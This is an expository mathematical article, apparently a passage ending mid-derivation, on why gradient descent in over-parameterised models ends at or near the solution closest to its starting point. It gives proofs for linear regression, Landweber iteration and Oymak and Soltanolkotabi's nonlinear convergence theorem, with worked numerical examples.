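# Why gradient descent in over-parameterised models ends near the closest global optimum to its starting point, and the bounds on how near

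## Many perfect fits, and what it means to find the closest one

Gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data, starts from some setting of the model's parameters, the numbers that training can adjust, and repeatedly moves them a small way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A model with more parameters than data points usually has infinitely many settings that fit the data perfectly, with zero training error. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) asks, "Among all zero-error solutions, which one does gradient descent find?" In linear regression, it finds the perfect fit closest to the starting point. In nonlinear models, including some neural networks, a weaker result holds under certain conditions. The distance from the start to the endpoint is at most a known multiple of the distance from the start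 to the closest perfect fit. These are examples of implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, in which training reaches some perfect fits rather than others although no explicit penalty separates them.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, a network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted the random labels perfectly but got only 9.78% of new photographs right, about what guessing achieves. Trained the same way on the true labels, it again fitted perfectly and got 85.75% right. A network this large could also fit the true training labels perfectly while misclassifying thousands of other photographs, so it matters which perfect fit training finds.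 This doesn't show that fits closer to the starting point predict better. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that no theorem yet connects properties such as a small parameter norm with good prediction.

### The residual, the Jacobian and the gradient

Suppose there are n data points, each an input xᵢ with a numerical label yᵢ, and a model with p parameters, which form a vector θ. Stack the model's n predictions into a vector f(θ) and the n labels into a vector y. The squared loss is

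L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − y‖²,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The loss is zero exactly when every prediction equals its label. A θ with this property is a zero-loss solution, or global optimum, and the set of all of them is the solution set S. Gradient descent starts at θ₀ and repeats the update

θ_{τ+1} = θ_τ − η ∇L(θ_τ),

where τ counts the steps, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. If the sequence converges, its limit is the endpoint θ∞. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, which is often easier to analyse.

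Two objects determine each step. The residual r = f(θ) − y is the vector of the n prediction errors, and its length ‖r‖ is the misfit. The Jacobian J is the n-by-p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th prediction with respect to the j-th parameter, so row i records how prediction i responds to a small change in each parameter. The loss is ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², and by the chain rule its derivative with respect to parameter j is Σᵢ rᵢJᵢⱼ. Collecting these derivatives for all j gives

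∇L(θ) = Jᵀr.

Each data point contributes its row of J to the step, weighted by its error. For any model, a single step can therefore move θ only within the span of the rows of J, which has at most n dimensions, although θ has p.

The smallest useful example, which Zhao also uses, has one data point and two parameters, θ = (a, b). The prediction is a + 2b and the label is 1, so the solution set is the line a + 2b = 1. At the start θ₀ = (0, 0), the prediction is 0, the residual is −1, the Jacobian is [1 2] and the gradient is (−1, −2). A step of size η = 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.2), where the prediction is 0.5. The next step leads to (0.15, 0.3), where it is 0.75. Every further step halves the residual, and the parameters converge to (0.2, 0.4), the point on the line closest to the origin.

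In that example the Jacobian is the same everywhere, because the model is linear in its parameters. Change the prediction to the product ab and the Jacobian becomes [b a], which varies with θ. Gradient descent then changes direction as it goes. Much of the theory of the nonlinear case is about how far J can change during training, and how evenly it responds to errors in different directions. Two numbers measure the evenness. Over a ball around θ₀, α is a lower bound and β an upper bound on the singular values of J, which means that

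α‖r‖ ≤ ‖Jᵀr‖ ≤ β‖r‖

for every vector r of n errors. The ratio β/α is the condition number of the Jacobian. If α is positive, the gradient cannot vanish inside the ball unless the residual does, so training cannot stall there at an imperfect fit.

### Why the solutions usually form a surface

A perfect fit has to satisfy n equations, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, in p unknowns. Each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of parameters, so p − n dimensions should remain. Cooper (2018) proved this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for any architecture whose predictions are smooth functions of the parameters. The set of perfect fits is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change.

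A model with one data point and the prediction a² + b² shows both qualifications. If the label is positive, the solutions form a circle, which has the expected 2 − 1 = 1 dimension. If the label is negative, there are no solutions. If the label is 0, the only solution is (0, 0), where the Jacobian [2a 2b] is zero. Cooper's proof applies the same reasoning to n equations. When solutions exist, the solution set can fail to have the expected dimension only if the rows of J are linearly dependent at some solution. Sard's theorem, a standard result of differential topology, rules this out for almost every label vector.

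At a solution where the rows of J are independent, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is JᵀJ, which has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero ones. So to second order, the loss rises in n directions and is flat in the other p − n. The surface is roughly like a valley with a level floor, though the floor may have more than a million dimensions.

When a model has several outputs, each output for each data point adds one equation. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) shows that with b outputs per data point, the solution set generically has dimension p − bn. Under squared loss, a network with ten class scores must therefore satisfy 500,000 equations to fit 50,000 training images exactly. If it has 1,649,402 parameters and a smooth activation (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), its solution set would have 1,149,402 dimensions, provided any solutions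 exist.

Having more parameters than equations does not guarantee a perfect fit. If the same input appears twice with different labels, no model can fit both. For distinct inputs, Cooper constructed perfect fits for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units, for a family of smooth activations. Zhang and colleagues did so for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Their network needs only 2n weights plus one for each input dimension. These constructions show that S is not empty, but training may end far from the solutions they produce.

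### Four different claims about closeness

Let θ* be the nearest solution, the member of S with the smallest distance d to θ₀. The phrase "gradient descent finds the closest global optimum" can stand for any of these:

- The endpoint is the nearest solution, θ∞ = θ*.
- The distance ratio, ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖ divided by d, stays below some constant.
- The endpoint gap, ‖θ∞ − θ*‖, is small compared with d.
- The path is short: the lengths of all the training steps add up to at most a constant times d.

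Some of these imply others. By the triangle inequality, the ratio is at most 1 + gap/d, so a small gap implies a ratio near 1. A short path implies a bounded ratio, because a path is at least as long as the straight line between its endpoints. The reverse implications fail, and a ratio near 1 can allow a larger gap than one might expect.

Suppose S is flat: a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, which mathematicians call an affine set. The segment from θ₀ to θ* then meets S at a right angle, while the segment from θ* to any other solution runs inside S. Pythagoras gives ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² = d² + gap², and therefore

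gap = d · √(ratio² − 1).

Even a ratio of 1.01 allows a gap of 0.14 d. A ratio of 1.1 allows 0.46 d, and a ratio of 2 allows 1.73 d. On the line a + 2b = 1, the solution (0, 0.5) is only 12% further from the origin than (0.2, 0.4), but the distance between the two solutions is half of d. For small gaps, the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the square of gap/d, so moving sideways along S barely changes the ratio.

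For a flat S, the warning is about what a bound on the ratio can prove, because gradient descent does better than such a bound guarantees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that for a smooth convex loss (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points) with a flat S and suitably small steps, the endpoint is exactly θ*. If S is not flat but the loss is still convex, the paper bounds the gap by d, and the triangle inequality then caps the ratio at 2, though this only weakly constrains where the endpoint lies.

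The discrepancy does occur in nonlinear models. In the product model with prediction ab and label 1, the solutions form the hyperbola ab = 1. Gradient flow from (2, 0) keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² change at equal rates, so it ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 4, at about (2.058, 0.486). The solution nearest the start is about (2.107, 0.475). The endpoint is 1.006 times as far from the start as the nearest solution is, but the two solutions are 0.1d apart, where d is the distance from the start to the nearest solution.

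If S is curved, the nearest solution may not be unique. For example, if the solutions form a circle and the starting point is its centre, they are all equally near. The ratio is then 1 for every solution, even though two of them can be 2d apart.

Even in linear regression, where gradient flow ends exactly at the closest global optimum, its path can be longer than the straight line to that optimum. Suppose the start is off by one unit in each of two perpendicular directions, and the loss curves a hundred times more steeply in one than in the other. Gradient flow removes the error in the steep direction almost completely before the error in the shallow one has changed much. Its path is therefore close to two sides of a square, with a length near 2, compared with 1.41 for the diagonal. With k directions of widely separated steepness, the path follows k edges of a k-dimensional cube, and the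 ratio of its length to the straight-line distance approaches √k.

Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, proved that this mechanism determines the worst case for least squares. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature, which is the square of the Jacobian's condition number. The path of gradient flow is at most (1 + 2.5√(log κ)) · d long, and some problems with enough dimensions have a path of at least 0.45√(log κ) · d. For κ equal to a million, the longest possible path is between 1.7 and 10.3 times d. The worst-case length grows slowly with κ, but no single constant multiple of d bounds the path length in every problem, even though all these paths end at θ*.

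Published results for nonlinear models differ in which of the four claims they establish. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, bound the distance ratio and the path length by a multiple of β/α, which leaves the endpoint gap largely undetermined. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, point out this difference and prove, under their own assumptions, that for starting points close to S the gap shrinks faster than the distance to S.

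## Linear regression, where the endpoint is exactly the nearest solution

In linear regression, the prediction for an input xᵢ is the inner product ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩. With the inputs as the rows of an n-by-p matrix X, the vector of predictions is f(θ) = Xθ, and the Jacobian equals X at every θ. Assume for now that the rows of X are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ p. Perfect fits then exist for any labels y, and the solution set S = {θ : Xθ = y} is flat.

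### The proof

The Jacobian is X, so every gradient Xᵀr is a linear combination of the data rows. Any parameter vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one in the span of the data rows and the other in the null space of X. The null space is the set of directions v with Xv = 0, along which no training prediction changes. Gradient steps change only the part in the row span, so the null-space part of θ stays equal to that of θ₀ throughout training.

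Training also has to reach zero loss. Substituting the update into r = Xθ − y gives a recursion for the residual:

r_{τ+1} = (I − ηXXᵀ) r_τ.

The n-by-n matrix XXᵀ has n positive eigenvalues λᵢ, which are the squares of the singular values of X. Each step multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλᵢ, so all the errors shrink to zero if 0 < η < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use the stricter limit η ≤ 1/λmax, under which no error along an eigenvector ever changes sign. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) gives 2/λmax as a necessary and sufficient limit. It is necessary only if the starting error has a component along the top eigenvector, as it does for almost every start. The errors shrink geometrically, so the step lengths do too, and their sum is finite. The parameters therefore converge to a point θ∞ with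 zero loss.

It remains to show that θ∞ is the nearest solution. Let θ′ be any other zero-loss solution. Since Xθ′ and Xθ∞ both equal y, the difference θ′ − θ∞ lies in the null space. The difference θ∞ − θ₀ lies in the span of the rows, because every step did. The two differences are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ∞‖².

Every other solution is therefore strictly further from θ₀ than θ∞ is.

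The same facts give a formula for the endpoint. Write θ∞ = θ₀ + Xᵀc for some vector c of n weights. The condition Xθ∞ = y then fixes c, and

θ∞ = θ₀ + X⁺(y − Xθ₀), where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. The step size does not appear in the formula. It affects only the route, which also has a closed form:

θ_τ = θ∞ + (I − ηXᵀX)^τ (θ₀ − θ∞).

The argument still works if some rows are linearly dependent but their labels are consistent, as when the same data point appears twice with the same label. XXᵀ has zero eigenvalues in this case, but the residual has no component along their eigenvectors. Since (XXᵀ)⁻¹ doesn't exist, the formula that uses it must be replaced by the general definition of the pseudo-inverse.

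### An example with three parameters

Suppose there are two data points, with inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and labels 2 and 1. Fitting both exactly requires 2θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. Nothing constrains θ₃, so the solutions form the line (1, 1, c). Gradient descent starts at θ₀ = (0, 0, 5).

The initial residual is (−2, −1) and the gradient is (−4, −1, 0). The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 4 and 1. At step size 0.25, each step multiplies the error in the first prediction by 1 − 0.25 · 4 = 0 and the error in the second by 0.75. The first step therefore fits the first data point exactly, and the remaining steps bring the second prediction closer to its target.

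| Step | Parameters | Misfit | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0, 5) | 2.236 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.25, 5) | 0.75 | 1.031 |
| 2 | (1, 0.4375, 5) | 0.5625 | 1.218 |
| 3 | (1, 0.578, 5) | 0.422 | 1.359 |
| limit | (1, 1, 5) | 0 | 1.781 |

The endpoint (1, 1, 5) is the point on the line of solutions nearest to the start, √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The path is 1.78 long, about 26% longer than the straight-line distance.

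Other step sizes below 0.5 lead to the same endpoint, but the lengths of their paths vary widely. Gradient flow follows a smooth curve of length 1.60. At step size 0.4, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.6 and 0.6, so the first parameter overshoots to 1.6, falls back to 0.64 and keeps oscillating around 1. The path is 4.12 long, almost three times the straight-line distance from start to endpoint, although no fixed step size guarantees faster convergence on this problem. At 0.5, which is 2/λmax, the first parameter alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

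### The nearest solution is usually not the smallest

Textbooks often say that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, meaning the perfect fit closest to the origin. In the example that is (1, 1, 0), which is 5.20 away from the start. Gradient descent reaches this solution only if θ₀ is zero or lies elsewhere in the span of the data rows, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains. For instance, it reaches (1, 1, 0) from (3, −2, 0). A random start almost never satisfies this condition when p > n. If each of 1,000 parameters starts at an independent standard normal value and there are 100 data points, the null-space part of the start has a length of about √900 = 30, and training leaves it unchanged.

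This leftover part has no effect on the training predictions, but it does affect predictions for new inputs. For the input (0, 0, 1), the endpoint (1, 1, 5) predicts 5 and the minimum-norm solution predicts 0. The two data points provide no evidence about which is better. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) states more generally that the starting point determines the component of the parameters that the data do not constrain, and that training leaves this component unchanged.

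It follows that any perfect fit can be the nearest one. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* shows that gradient descent started at any chosen solution plus any combination of data rows returns to that solution. The paper also uses simulations with 20 data points and 60 features to test whether changing the start can improve predictions. Some coefficients started at the values that a regression on each feature alone would give, and the rest started at zero. Giving a nonzero start to a feature that mattered in the true model lowered the prediction error below that of the minimum-norm solution, while doing so for an unimportant feature raised it. When more features were given nonzero starts in order of true importance, nearly every resulting model beat the minimum-norm one. When they were added in random order, the models generally got worse. A real analyst would not know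 the true order, so the experiment is evidence that the start matters but doesn't show how to choose it.

An explicit penalty on the size of the parameters removes this dependence on the starting point. Ridge regression adds (ρ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, with ρ > 0. The penalised loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from anywhere. With ρ = 0.01 and step size 0.25, the third parameter in the example shrinks by a factor of 0.9975 at every step, so it halves about every 277 steps. The endpoint is about (0.998, 0.990, 0), compared with (1, 1, 5) without the penalty, so even a tiny ρ moves the endpoint by about 5 if training runs long enough.

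As ρ goes to zero, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm solution. Zhao presents this limit as an explicit counterpart to gradient descent from the origin. For any other starting point θ₀, the matching penalty is (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², and the minimiser of the penalised loss tends to the solution nearest θ₀.

### Landweber iteration

Gradient descent on least squares is older than machine learning. In 1951 Lawrence Landweber proposed it for integral equations of the form Kx = y, in which x is an unknown function, y is the measured data and K is a linear operator that smooths x. Many different x, or wildly different ones, can produce almost the same y, and mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. Landweber's method repeats

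x_k = x_{k−1} + ωK\*(y − Kx_{k−1}),

where K\* plays the part of Xᵀ and ω is the step size. The lecture-style treatment in *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) traces the iteration further back, to Lewis Fry Richardson, who also pioneered numerical weather prediction. It proves convergence to the minimum-norm solution in the same way as above: from x₀ = 0, every iterate stays in the range of K\*, which is perpendicular to the null space of K.

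In this field the unchanged null-space part is often a nuisance. *CNN-based regularisation for CT image reconstructions* (2022) applies the iteration to X-ray tomography, where x is an image of the inside of the body and y is the X-ray measurements. The null space consists of image patterns that do not affect the measurements. The iteration cannot correct such patterns in the starting guess, and the paper describes them as most likely wrong.

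One complication that carries over from inverse problems to regression is speed. The singular values of a smoothing operator tend to zero, so there is no smallest eigenvalue to guarantee a geometric rate. *Tikhonov and Landweber convergence rates* (2015) shows that, for an operator with no null space, the error after k steps falls like a power of 1/k exactly when the difference between solution and start has little weight on the directions with small singular values. Errors in those directions take very long to correct.

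The other complication is noise. Suppose the two inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0), the true parameters are (1, 1, 0), and a measurement error of 0.1 changes the second label from 0.01 to 0.11. The perfect fit nearest the origin is now (1, 11, 0), far from the true parameters. If gradient descent starts from zero with step size 1, its second parameter passes the true value of 1 after about 950 steps, is near 7 after 10,000, and then continues slowly towards 11.

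*Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) calls this pattern semi-convergence, meaning that the iterates first approach the truth and then move away from it. The usual remedy is to stop early. One common rule, the discrepancy principle, stops as soon as the misfit falls to slightly more than the size of the noise. With a threshold of 1.05 times the noise, it would stop this example after about 465 steps, with the second parameter at 0.5. Only training to zero loss reaches the nearest perfect fit, which can be a poor estimate when the labels are noisy and there are small singular values.

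### What the proof needs, and a nonlinear model that has it

The endpoint is the solution nearest the starting point because every update lies in one fixed subspace and S is a flat set perpendicular to that subspace. The squared loss is used only to show that training converges. In the product model with prediction ab, the updates do not stay in one fixed subspace and S is not flat.

Changing the algorithm can also break the argument. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one data point at a time, stays in the subspace because each update is a multiple of a single row. Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, generally leaves the subspace, and mirror descent ends at the solution nearest by a different measure of distance.

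Some nonlinear models satisfy both conditions. Let the prediction be φ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩), where φ is a strictly increasing function from numbers to numbers. Statisticians call this a generalised linear model, and in machine learning it is a network with a single unit. Since φ never takes the same value twice, a prediction equals its label exactly when ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ). These equations are linear in θ, so S is flat. The gradient is

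∇L(θ) = Σᵢ (φ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩) − yᵢ) φ′(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩) xᵢ,

which is still a combination of the data rows. The Jacobian does change during training, but only in the lengths of its rows, whose directions stay fixed. The Pythagoras argument then applies unchanged, and if training reaches zero loss, it does so at the nearest solution.

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove the result in this conditional form. They consider gradient flow, require φ only to be strictly monotonic, and assume that the flow converges to a point with zero loss. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove convergence too, at the price of a stronger condition on φ. Its derivative must be continuous and lie between two positive constants, γ ≤ φ′(z) ≤ Γ, for every z. For step sizes up to 1/(Γ²λmax), they show that

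‖θ_τ − θ\*‖ ≤ (1 − ηγ²λmin)^τ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖,

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The bound measures the distance to the nearest solution itself, which shrinks at every step.

By the mean value theorem, each error φ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩) − yᵢ equals the slope of φ at some intermediate point times ⟨xᵢ, θ − θ\*⟩. The gradient is therefore XᵀDX(θ − θ\*), where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are products of two slopes and so lie between γ² and Γ². The difference θ − θ\* starts in the span of the rows and stays there. Within that span, XᵀDX stretches any vector by a factor between γ²λmin and Γ²λmax, so a small enough step shrinks the difference by at least the factor in the bound.

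Summing the steps also bounds the path length by (Γ²λmax)/(γ²λmin) times the distance d from θ₀ to θ\*. For smaller steps, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduce this multiple to its square root. These bounds can be loose. In the three-parameter example, passing both predictions through φ(z) = z + ½ sin z, whose slope lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and changing the labels to φ(2) and φ(1) leaves the solution set unchanged. Gradient descent from (0, 0, 5) again ends at (1, 1, 5). The bounds on its path length are 36d, or 6d with smaller steps, but the first two parameters each rise steadily from 0 to 1 and the third never moves, so the path is shorter than 2, which is 1.41d.

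The lower bound γ on the slope rules out many familiar functions. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is strictly increasing, so Vardi and Shamir's theorem covers it, but its slope tends to zero at both ends. Take one data point with an input of length 1 and a label of 0.5, and start where ⟨x, θ⟩ = 20. The slope there is about two billionths, and gradient descent with step size 1 takes roughly a billion steps to get near the solution. If the label is 0 or 1, no finite θ fits it. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that adding a small linear term to a non-decreasing function restores the lower bound, though the guaranteed rate then depends on the square of that small slope. For a ReLU unit, every θ in a half-space fits a label of zero, so S need not be flat and the proof no longer applies.

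## The general guarantee for nonlinear models

When predictions are nonlinear in the parameters, the solution set usually curves. The loss is then not convex in any ball around a solution, however small, so convex analysis does not apply. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explain why in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. Inside a ball, the points where a convex function reaches its minimum form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A curved surface does not contain those segments. For example, in the product model with prediction ab and label 1, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss has determinant (1 − ab)(3ab − 1). This is negative wherever ab is slightly more than 1, but it would never be negative for a convex function.

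Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem makes assumptions only about the Jacobian inside one ball around the starting point, so it does not require the loss to be convex.

### The theorem

Let r₀ be the residual at the start, so that ‖r₀‖ is the initial misfit, and consider the ball of radius

R = 4‖r₀‖/α

around θ₀. The first assumption is that at every θ in this ball, all singular values of J lie between α and β, with α > 0. The lower bound means that for any combination of prediction errors, some small change of the parameters reduces the misfit by at least α per unit of distance moved. The upper bound limits how fast predictions can change. Moving the parameters a distance s inside the ball changes the vector of predictions by at most βs.

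The second assumption limits how much J varies inside the ball. It comes in two versions, and either is enough:

- **Bounded variation.** For any two points in the ball, ‖J(θ₂) − J(θ₁)‖ ≤ α²/(2β), where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. If β is 10α, J may change by only a twentieth of α.
- **Smooth variation.** For some number L, ‖J(θ₂) − J(θ₁)‖ ≤ L‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. Here L can have any size, but a large L forces small steps.

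With bounded variation, the step size η can be anything up to 1/(2β²). With smooth variation the limit is

η ≤ 1/(2β²) · min(1, α²/(L‖r₀‖)).

Gradient descent on linear regression converges for any η below 2/β², four times the first limit. Steps near or above the point of instability can change which solution training reaches. For a single equation, *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that gradient descent with a large step size acts like descent on the curvature of the loss along the solution set.

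Under these assumptions, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove three bounds for gradient descent from θ₀:

‖r_τ‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)^τ ‖r₀‖²,

(α/4)‖θ_τ − θ₀‖ + ‖r_τ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖,

Σ_τ ‖θ_{τ+1} − θ_τ‖ ≤ 4‖r₀‖/α.

The first bound implies that the misfit falls to zero at a geometric rate. The second limits the distance from the start in terms of the misfit already removed, and the third limits the path length. A corollary shows that the distance from θ₀ to any iterate and the length of the whole path are both at most (4β/α)·d, where d is the distance from θ₀ to the nearest solution θ\*. The theorem proves that a perfect fit exists rather than assuming it.

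The factor 4 comes from a convenient choice of constants. The paper's general version has an adjustable number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how closely J at the start of a step represents J along the rest of that step. Define

ζ = (λ − ηβ²/2) α.

The radius of the ball and the bound on the path length are then both ‖r₀‖/ζ, and the bound on the distance ratio is β/ζ. With λ = 1/2 and η = 1/(2β²), ζ equals α/4. As λ approaches 1 and η approaches 0, ζ approaches α, so the radius shrinks towards ‖r₀‖/α and the ratio bound towards β/α. With bounded variation, the general limit on changes in J is (1 − λ)α²/β, so a λ near 1 requires J to be almost constant. With smooth variation, it only requires smaller steps, since the limit becomes

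η ≤ (1/β²) · min(λ, 2(1 − λ)α²/(L‖r₀‖)).

Training then takes more steps.

### An example with two parameters

The product model's Jacobian [b a] has a single singular value, √(a² + b²), which is the distance of (a, b) from the origin. If the model starts at (5, 0), the initial misfit is 1, and trying α = 4 gives a ball of radius 1. Every point in this ball is between 4 and 6 from the origin, so the first assumption holds with α = 4 and β = 6.

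J changes by exactly as much as the parameters do, so smooth variation holds with L = 1. Bounded variation fails because J changes by 2 across the ball, above the limit of 16/12 ≈ 1.33. Since α²/(L‖r₀‖) is 16, the step size can be as large as 1/72. For that step size ζ = 1, and the sum of the misfit and the distance travelled should never exceed its initial value of 1.

| Step | Misfit | Guaranteed upper bound on misfit | Distance travelled | Misfit + distance |
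| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.943 | 0.069 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.889 | 0.115 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.838 | 0.144 | 0.422 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The endpoint, about (5.003, 0.200), is 1.0003 times as far from the start as the nearest solution. The theorem guarantees only that this ratio is at most 4 · 6/4 = 6. As the step size η tends to zero, the ball can shrink to a radius of 0.21, the singular values inside it lie between 4.79 and 5.21, and the bound on the ratio falls to 1.09.

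No choice of constants satisfies the theorem's assumptions when gradient descent starts from (2, 0). For any positive step size, the radius R must exceed 1/α, but α can be at most 2 − R, the distance from the origin to the closest point of the ball. These requirements conflict because R(2 − R) is never more than 1. Gradient flow from (2, 0) still ends at a solution only 1.006 times as far away as the nearest one, so the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for a good endpoint.

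### The proof, first for infinitely small steps

With gradient flow, the parameters move with velocity −Jᵀr, so their speed is ‖Jᵀr‖. The predictions move with velocity −JJᵀr, and therefore ½‖r‖² falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖². Dividing by ‖r‖ shows that the misfit itself falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Per unit of distance moved, the fall in misfit is

‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖,

which the first assumption places between α and β. The initial misfit is ‖r₀‖ and the misfit can't go below zero, so the whole path has length at most ‖r₀‖/α. In a direction with a small singular value, the misfit falls slowly but the parameters also move slowly, which is why a slow phase of training need not add much distance.

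### The proof for steps of finite size

In gradient descent, J can change in the middle of a step. Let J̄ be the average of J along the segment from θ_τ to θ_{τ+1}. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in predictions is exactly J̄ times the change in parameters, and the change in parameters is −ηJᵀr_τ. So

r_{τ+1} = (I − ηJ̄Jᵀ) r_τ.

In linear regression J̄ and J both equal X, and this is the recursion from the exact case. In general, J̄Jᵀ is not symmetric, and if J̄ were very different from J, the step could increase the misfit. The second assumption prevents that. Write g = ‖Jᵀr_τ‖ for the length of the gradient. Replacing J by J̄ changes the quantity r_τᵀJJᵀr_τ = g² by at most ‖J̄ − J‖ · ‖r_τ‖ · g. Since ‖J̄ − J‖ ≤ (1 − λ)α²/β and α‖r_τ‖ ≤ g, that is at most (1 − λ)g², and so

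r_τᵀJ̄Jᵀr_τ ≥ λg².

Under smooth variation, J̄ differs from J by at most L/2 times the length of the step, and the step is at most ηβ‖r₀‖ long. The limit on η that involves L keeps this difference small enough.

Expanding ‖r_{τ+1}‖² with the recursion gives a term −2η r_τᵀJ̄Jᵀr_τ, which is at most −2ηλg², and a term η²‖J̄Jᵀr_τ‖², which is at most η²β²g². Together,

‖r_{τ+1}‖² ≤ ‖r_τ‖² − 2η(λ − ηβ²/2) g².

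Two of the theorem's conclusions follow from this inequality. Since g ≥ α‖r_τ‖ and ηβ² ≤ λ, the squared misfit shrinks by at least the factor 1 − λα²η at every step, which is the geometric rate. Taking square roots gives

‖r_{τ+1}‖ ≤ ‖r_τ‖ − η(λ − ηβ²/2) g²/‖r_τ‖.

The step has length ηg, and g/‖r_τ‖ is at least α. The misfit therefore falls by at least ζ times the step length, as in gradient flow but with ζ in place of α.

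Oymak and Soltanolkotabi express this with a potential, a quantity that they track through training:

V_τ = ‖r_τ‖ + ζ · (distance travelled up to step τ).

Each step lengthens the path by ηg, which raises the second term of V by ζηg, and lowers the first term by at least as much. So V never rises above its initial value ‖r₀‖, and the path is at most ‖r₀‖/ζ long. Because the path is at least as long as the straight line from θ₀ to θ_τ, ζ‖θ_τ − θ₀‖ + ‖r_τ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖ at every step.

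### Why the argument is not circular

The proof must show that the iterates stay inside the ball, because the bounds on J hold only there. It uses those same bounds to show this, but the order of the induction keeps the argument from being circular.

Suppose that the iterates up to θ_τ are in the ball and that ζ‖θ_τ − θ₀‖ + ‖r_τ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖. The next step has length ηg, which is at most ηβ‖r_τ‖. This uses J only at θ_τ, a point already known to be in the ball. Because η ≤ 1/β² and ζ ≤ α ≤ β, the step is no longer than ‖r_τ‖/ζ. Hence

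‖θ_{τ+1} − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖θ_τ − θ₀‖ + ‖r_τ‖/ζ ≤ ‖r₀‖/ζ = R,

and θ_{τ+1} is in the ball too. A ball is convex, so the whole segment between the two iterates lies inside it. Only now does the proof use the bounds on J along that segment, to show that the potential has not risen. That gives the inequality for θ_{τ+1}, and the induction continues. At the start the inequality holds trivially, because the distance is zero.

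So the remaining misfit limits how much farther the parameters can move. An iterate near the edge of the ball must have a small misfit, so its next steps are too short to take it outside. The behaviour of J outside the ball therefore doesn't affect training from θ₀.

The step lengths have a finite sum, so the iterates converge to a point θ∞ in the ball. The misfit tends to zero and f is continuous, so θ∞ fits every label exactly.

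The radius depends on α, and α must be a bound over a ball of that radius. This condition has to be checked because some starting points fail it, such as (2, 0) in the product model.

A more obvious proof bounds the step lengths and the misfits separately. Each step is at most ηβ times the current misfit, and the misfits shrink geometrically, so the step lengths sum to at most 2β‖r₀‖/α². This is the radius in the corresponding theorem of Liu and colleagues, and it bounds the distance ratio by 2(β/α)². If β/α is 100, that bound is 20,000, compared with 400 from the convenient constants in this section's theorem and 100 in the limit of small steps. The separate bounds give a larger radius because they combine the longest possible steps with the slowest possible progress, which cannot occur in the same step.

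Other proofs use similar local conditions. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, derives convergence to zero loss from a local PL inequality, a lower bound on the squared gradient norm relative to the loss. Under a PL inequality, Gupta and colleagues bound the path length by a multiple of √κ, where κ is the condition number of the loss. For a linear model √κ is β/α, so their bound has the same form.

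### From the path to the distance ratio

The comparison with the nearest solution now takes two lines:

ζ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖,

‖r₀‖ = ‖f(θ\*) − f(θ₀)‖ ≤ β‖θ\* − θ₀‖ = βd.

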